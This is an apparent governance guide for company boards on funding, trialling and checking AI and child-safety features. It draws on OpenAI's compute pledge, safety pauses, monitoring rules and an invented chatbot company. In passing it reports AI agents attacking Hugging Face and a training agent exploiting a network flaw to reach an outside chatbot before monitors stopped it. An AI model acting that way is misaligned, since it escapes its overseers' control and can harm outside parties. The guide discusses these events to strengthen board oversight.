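Choosing words that suit the audience is usually honest. Kate, an ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues, rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers, and tells them she is there "to help you make a better product". This is honest if the product will be better. It would be dishonest to say so about a feature that makes a chatbot slower and more annoying for most adults, even if the feature is worth having.

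Exaggerating a risk to win support misleads directors. If the safety team thinks there could be between 100 and 400 bad conversations a year, a slide that mentions only the 400 is misleading. Telling directors that a law requires a feature is also misleading if the lawyers think only that it might. The temptation to do this is strong because legal requirements end arguments quickly. A vivid scenario exercise can also make a risk seem more likely than it is, so directors should see the estimated probability next to the scenario.

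Hiding costs is just as bad. A proposer who expects a feature to reduce revenue by 2% should not tell the board 1% and hope that a trial supports the lower figure. The managers in the hospital study often toned down radical ideas and presented big changes in small pieces. A proposer can reasonably ask for age estimation this year and parental controls next year, provided the board knows that both are coming. If age estimation is useless without the controls, asking for it alone hides most of the cost.

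Each director should hear the same facts in private talks. Telling one that the feature is a modest experiment and another that it will transform child safety may win both votes, but the two will eventually learn that they were told different things. The board still needs a proper discussion at the meeting, because somebody may raise a point that nobody had considered and because courts look at how directors informed themselves. It is fair to test a decision by asking how it would look in a newspaper, but it is coercion to threaten to give the newspaper the story unless directors vote a certain way.

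Advocates of a safety feature should describe the risk accurately, even when they are sure that children are in danger and may feel that a little exaggeration is justified. Money spent on an overstated risk is not available for a worse one, and directors who catch a safety team inflating its numbers will discount its next warning, which may be accurate. Opponents of a feature have the same obligation. An executive who knowingly presents delayed revenue as lost revenue is misleading the board.

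### A 90-day trial

When directors disagree about a number, a limited trial may settle the matter better than more argument. Staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues liked to try new methods first on small products, where a failure would do little damage. At some companies, an optional review became compulsory after product teams had got used to it.

The directors of the invented chatbot company disagree most about lost revenue. The finance staff expect age estimation and parental controls to cost 2% of the company's $900 million annual revenue, or $18 million, in which case the feature would lose $7 million a year overall. The safety team thinks the lost revenue will be closer to 1%. At 1%, or $9 million, the feature would gain the company $2 million a year.

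| Share of revenue lost | Lost revenue per year | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $4.5 million | +$6.5 million |
| 1% | $9 million | +$2 million |
| 1.5% | $13.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| 2% | $18 million | −$7 million |

The company could test this by giving the feature to a random group of users for 90 days and comparing their spending with that of a second random group without it. The groups have to be large. Suppose the chatbot has 20 million users, a fifth of whom pay the same subscription. With 100,000 people in each group, chance could easily shift the measured loss by almost two percentage points in either direction, so the company could not tell a 1% loss from a 2% loss. With a million people in each group, the margin shrinks to a little over half a point.

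Even at that size, the trial puts little revenue at risk. A million users would normally bring in about $11 million over 90 days, and 2% of that is about $220,000. For the trial, the company could rent age-estimation software from a supplier and build a basic version of the controls, which would postpone most of the $12 million development cost until after the vote.

The directors should agree before the trial on how they will use its result. Sandlin and colleagues list pilots without preset success thresholds, and leaders who are reluctant to end failing pilots, among the warning signs for a board. The natural threshold here is a loss of about 1.2%, at which the feature breaks even. The board should also fix the date of the vote, because opponents who expect to lose can easily use a trial to delay it. If staff already know that the chatbot gives dangerous answers to teenagers, they should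 correct those answers at once for all users, including the comparison group.

Suppose the trial measures a loss of 1%. The true figure is then probably between 0.5% and 1.5%, so the yearly result could range from a gain of about $6.5 million to a loss of about $2.5 million. The director who objected to the cost will probably vote yes, since the best estimate is now a gain and the plausible loss is small. A careful director might first ask about customers who pay once a year. Most of them would not have had a chance to cancel within 90 days, so the trial may have missed some of the loss.

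A director who doubts that the chatbot injures anyone has less reason to change position. The $2 million gain includes $18 million a year in avoided liability, and this director may not believe in most of that. Without those savings, the feature would lose $16 million a year even after a successful trial. The trial is too small to settle whether the chatbot injures people. The company expected the feature to prevent 30 serious injuries a year, which averages fewer than one among a twentieth of its users over 90 days. The proposer should give this director better evidence from users' conversations with the chatbot instead of repeating the revenue result.

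A director who doubts that the feature works should look at how many families in the trial linked their accounts. If a third did, more than the one in five that the safety team had assumed, the director has a good reason to support it. If only 3% did, the revenue loss may have been small mainly because users never noticed the controls. The director could then vote no, or ask for a version that parents have to accept or decline when a teenager signs up.

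The result should partly reassure the director who fears losing users to rivals, because most users in the trial could have switched to another chatbot and few did. But only one user in 20 had seen the feature, so competitors had no reason to advertise against it, and they might do so after a full launch. This director might vote for the feature if management agrees to report how many users leave for rivals. A director who fears setting a precedent may be comfortable with the trial as a precedent, because future proposals would have to go through the same kind of test.

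The director who worries about records may have opposed the trial from the start because it would produce another document. Once the result is on file, a refusal would be harder to defend in court than before, because the board would have turned down a protection for children that its own figures suggested would pay for itself. This argument might persuade the director if better ones have failed.

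## Funding the feature, setting conditions and checking that it works

After a trial, directors can approve the feature outright or in stages, attach conditions, hold the product back until the feature is ready, reject the feature, or refuse it for now and set a date to reconsider.

### The board's options and the minutes

| Decision | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence is good and the company could reverse the feature cheaply | Nobody checks the results |
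| Approve in stages | Directors disagree about a figure that a first stage would measure | The first stage never ends |
| Approve with conditions | The feature is sound but depends on further work | Management launches and puts off the further work |
| Delay the product | The product could do serious harm without the feature | Staff come under pressure to call an unfinished feature ready |
| Refuse, with a date for review | The evidence is weak or the cost is likely to fall | The date passes and nobody notices |

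When a board releases money in stages, management has a reason to collect results because it needs them to get the rest. If the board instead approves everything at once with a condition attached, management has to meet the condition later, when the engineers may have moved on to other work. The condition therefore needs a deadline and an automatic consequence. For example, a board could let a chatbot's voice mode go on sale on condition that parental alerts cover voice within 60 days, and add that the company will switch voice off for under-18s on day 61 unless the directors vote to keep it.

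A board can withdraw part of a product that is already on sale, when it is too late to delay the launch. Meta's management did this when it stopped teenagers from using the company's AI characters until parental controls were ready.

When a board rejects a feature that is getting cheaper, it makes sense to set a date for reconsidering it. Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests, for example, became cheaper within a year. Without a date, the proposal comes back only if someone in the company is willing to raise it again and risk a second rejection.

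The minutes should let someone who wasn't in the room reconstruct the decision years later. The company secretary, who usually writes them, should record the exact decision, the papers the directors had read, the options they considered and their main reasons. The minutes should also name any director who objected, or who stayed out of the vote because of a conflict of interest. If the board refuses the feature, the secretary should note what evidence would change the directors' minds, so that management knows what to bring to the review.

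Each condition needs a named executive, a figure and a date. "Management will monitor the effect on teenagers" is too vague for the board to check at its next meeting. The board could instead require the head of product to report on 1 March what share of teenage users have an account linked to a parent's.

The secretary doesn't need to write down who said what. Directors are less likely to think aloud if they expect a transcript, and a court mainly wants to see that they were informed and took the risk seriously. Once the board has approved the minutes, it should not change them, because a correction after an accident will look like a cover-up even if it is accurate.

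### Staff, computing power, time and authority

A safety feature can have an approved budget and still fail for lack of computing power, time or authority.

AI companies ration their chips, so a safety team with money may still have to wait for them. Some safety work needs many chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring models during training and testing takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the models does. If a board approves such monitoring without deciding whose chips it will use, research managers will have to compete for them.

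The release schedule needs time for repairs as well as tests. If the plan allows two weeks for testing and sets the launch for the following Monday, the testers know that any serious problem they find will delay the launch.

Somebody also needs the authority to stop work without first persuading the people who want it to continue. OpenAI described such a rule in August 2026. When its monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that there is a danger.

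Directors can check all of this with a few figures each quarter:

- people actually working on the feature, next to the number of jobs the board approved
- computing power used, next to the amount promised, with any requests that managers refused
- days between the final test report and the launch
- times that someone used the power to stop work, and whether an executive overruled them

The finance or internal audit staff should supply the figures, and the safety team should be able to comment on them directly. The EU's Code expects companies to give their risk staff enough people and computing power, but a board has to decide how much is enough. When Nick Clegg asked for more staff at Meta, a finance executive at least answered him in writing. Directors are less likely to notice when a team is promised a budget but never receives it.

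### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for "superalignment", its name for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. According to CIO Dive, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Fortune reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

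Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike on X that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. He neither denied the complaint nor gave any figures. Fortune's sources were anonymous, though Leike's complaint under his own name makes their account more credible.

The pledge was also hard to check. OpenAI had promised the computing power "over the next four years", which could mean a fifth of its 2023 chips throughout that time, or a smaller share each year that added up to a fifth. Even on the more generous reading, the pledged share of OpenAI's computing power would have shrunk quickly as the company grew. If a company has 100,000 chips when it makes the pledge and a million three years later, a fifth of the original chips is only 2% of the new total.

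A board could avoid both problems by promising a set share of the chips the company runs each month, such as 5%, and having the finance staff report the actual share every quarter.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI moved the superalignment team's members into other research groups in 2024. Two years later, it reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which worked out whether models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI did this at the end of July, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

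OpenAI disputed this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, which admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

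The two accounts describe much the same arrangement but differ on whether specialists who report to one executive still make up a team. Whether Constantin is right that no single team now has a complete view depends on how much Jain's office does to combine the specialists' work. Combining it could matter because the Hugging Face attack was both a cybersecurity failure and a loss of control over AI agents, and a specialist in either subject might have noticed only one of the two problems.

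OpenAI's safety leadership was changing as well. Not For Private Gain notes that the head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack.

Directors can settle the question better than outsiders can. They could ask how many people worked full time on these assessments in June and in September, and who now writes the combined recommendation on a model. They would learn more from the answers than from whether the team has kept its name.

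### Who works for the Safety and Security Committee

The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are part-time directors, so they need staff to read incident reports and follow up on conditions. When the company restructured in 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted one of OpenAI's sharpest critics as "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

A year later there was no public sign that it had. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the nonprofit had any dedicated oversight staff. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and has since recruited people to run its grant programmes, but as of September it had no chief executive. Under the agreements with California and Delaware, the company must supply the nonprofit with staff and resources at no cost. The contract that sets out this support is secret, and the campaign rates OpenAI as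 "potentially noncompliant".

OpenAI does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. Bret Taylor came closest when he testified that the company "ensures safety" while the nonprofit makes grants, which suggests he expected safety staff to work for the company.

The committee may well get help from company employees, and the campaign's failure to find dedicated staff does not prove there are none. But employees whose promotions depend on management are poorly placed to check its work. OpenAI's outside assessors provide some independent checking, since Transluce will give the committee its full findings, but Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks. Two or three permanent staff reporting to the committee's chair could check whether management kept its promises, and they would cost very little compared with a training run.

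### How OpenAI delayed its own models

OpenAI stopped or slowed its own work several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused the research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It disclosed that pause on 18 August and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, after tightening its security rules.

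OpenAI had also slowed work on Astra, the model that it later rated Critical for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Anthropic, its main rival, saw no need for a similar pause and said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman seems to have felt the pressure of going alone. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that he told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

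A second pause began on 20 September, when an agent in training found a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job kept running for about another two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule from August applied to this alert, staff missed the limit by a wide margin. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two separate barriers.

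OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene", according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. This system would have helped in September only if staff had already decided to stop the job but had no quick way to do it. Directors should therefore ask how long it takes to get from the first alert to the stop, including the time staff take to decide.

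On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to codify this. A board could already require such a document before a paused run restarts, so that fixing the latest fault is not enough to resume training.

Management appears to have made all these decisions. OpenAI's statements of 18 August and 1 September use "we" and never mention the board, which fits the company's written policy that leadership decides and the SSC oversees. The SSC may still have asked for some of the delays. The two that Kolter described under oath came earlier, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether the SSC requested, approved or only heard about the later ones. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's executives will hold back a model they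 consider unsafe, but little evidence of what would happen if the executives wanted to go ahead and the directors did not.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out when such decisions should come up. It divides a model's life into three stages, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The later stages depend more on alignment, or getting the model itself to behave as its developers intend.

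| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for real work | The model's own alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | The model's own alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

The move to internal deployment may deserve more of a board's attention than it seems to. Nihon Jiji Shimbun explains that a model at that stage can access the internet, the company's internal chat and its source code, and OpenAI itself describes this as a major change in risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, "may" check the decisions at each stage but isn't required to. The SSC oversees those decisions, but nothing in the published account requires its consent before employees start using a model. A board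 that wanted a say could reserve that decision for itself in the committee's charter.

### Why a launch is not a success

Instagram's "take a break" feature prompts people who have been scrolling for a while to stop. Very few teenagers used it when they had to turn it on themselves. After Meta introduced separate teen accounts in 2024, it turned the reminder on by default for those accounts.

Meta could have done this sooner. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the testimony of George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023. His team had argued for switching the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers, because people are far more likely to use a feature that is on by default. The team didn't get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko said, referring to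 measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products.

Volichenko left Meta because he felt its values differed from his, and a state's lawyers called him as a witness, so his view of the company's motives deserves some caution. But his account of the refusal is plausible. A reminder that hardly anyone uses barely reduces engagement, while one that works may reduce it a good deal. Managers who judge a safety feature by its effect on engagement will therefore tend to prefer the least effective version.

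Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, objected in court to the focus on one feature and said the company launches many and tries to improve them over time. That approach is reasonable if somebody measures whether the features improve. Jurors at the same trial saw an internal document about regulation that included the line, "Sometimes we comply in the most minimal or literal way possible." The Instagram executive whom lawyers questioned about it did not remember whether he had written it.

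Turning a safety feature on by default doesn't guarantee that it works either. A teenager can dismiss a reminder in half a second, so the share of accounts with reminders switched on shows only how many people see them. A board should track four measures after a launch.

**Use** is the share of intended users for whom the feature is working. For parental controls, that means the share of teenagers with a linked parent who still receives the alerts, not the number of parents who once opened the settings page.

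**Harm prevented** is the hardest to measure, because a company rarely learns what happens to users after they close the app. It can count events that come shortly before the harm, such as conversations about self-harm in which no adult got an alert. Laboratory tests also help. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model. But such results only show what a safeguard can do under test conditions, and real attackers may try something the testers did not.

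A company needs to count **wrongly restricted users** separately. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that extra checks could interrupt legitimate work, including cybersecurity work. It said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, but did not estimate how much. At the invented chatbot company, software that mistakes 2% of 18 million adults for teenagers would restrict 360,000 people. If only 40,000 of them appeal, the rest may not have noticed or may have left, so the number of appeals is a poor measure of how many people were wrongly restricted.

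The cost of the feature should include computing and any drop in use, as well as its budget. The finance staff should compare this total with the forecast the board voted on, because a forecast revised after launch can make almost any result look like a success.

### The invented company decides

The directors of the invented chatbot company approve age estimation and parental controls in stages. They release $3 million of the $12 million building cost for the 90-day trial. Management gets the other $9 million only if the trial meets four targets recorded in the minutes.

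| Target | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue of no more than 1.2% | 1% | 1.1% |
| At least 20% of teenagers have a linked parent | 12% | 35% |
| Alerts reach linked parents in at least 60% of tests | 60% | 60% |
| No more than 3% of adults get the teenage version | 2% | 2% |

The first trial misses one target because too few parents sign up. If the board had approved all the funding at the start, the company would probably have launched the feature anyway and promised to improve it. Instead, the team has a reason to find out what went wrong, and it learns that most parents never saw the invitation. It changes the product so that a parent has to accept or decline the controls before a teenager can keep using it. The first trial cost only $2 million, so the team tests the new version with the remaining $1 million. The new version meets all four targets, and the directors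 release the $9 million.

They also set a review for a year after the full launch. By then, lost revenue has reached 1.3%, or $11.7 million a year. If the earlier estimates for avoided liability and kept contracts still hold, the feature loses $700,000 a year instead of breaking even. But removing it would not recover the money already spent on building it. Counting only future costs and benefits, keeping the feature is worth about $3.3 million a year.

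The safety results are more disappointing. The team still finds about 200 conversations a year in which the chatbot responds badly to a teenager who mentions self-harm. Since 35% of teenagers are linked to a parent and alerts work 60% of the time, parents should have received alerts about 42 of these conversations. The records show only 30 alerts, because just a quarter of the teenagers in these conversations had a linked parent. That leaves 170 conversations without an alert, and the board had decided to accept no more than 50.

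The directors keep the feature, but better parental controls alone are unlikely to get them to 50. They ask the head of product for a plan to improve the chatbot's answers, which would also protect teenagers whose parents never link an account. If the plan doesn't arrive within 60 days, the chatbot will answer any mention of self-harm by a user under 18 with a fixed message and a crisis line number until the board decides otherwise.
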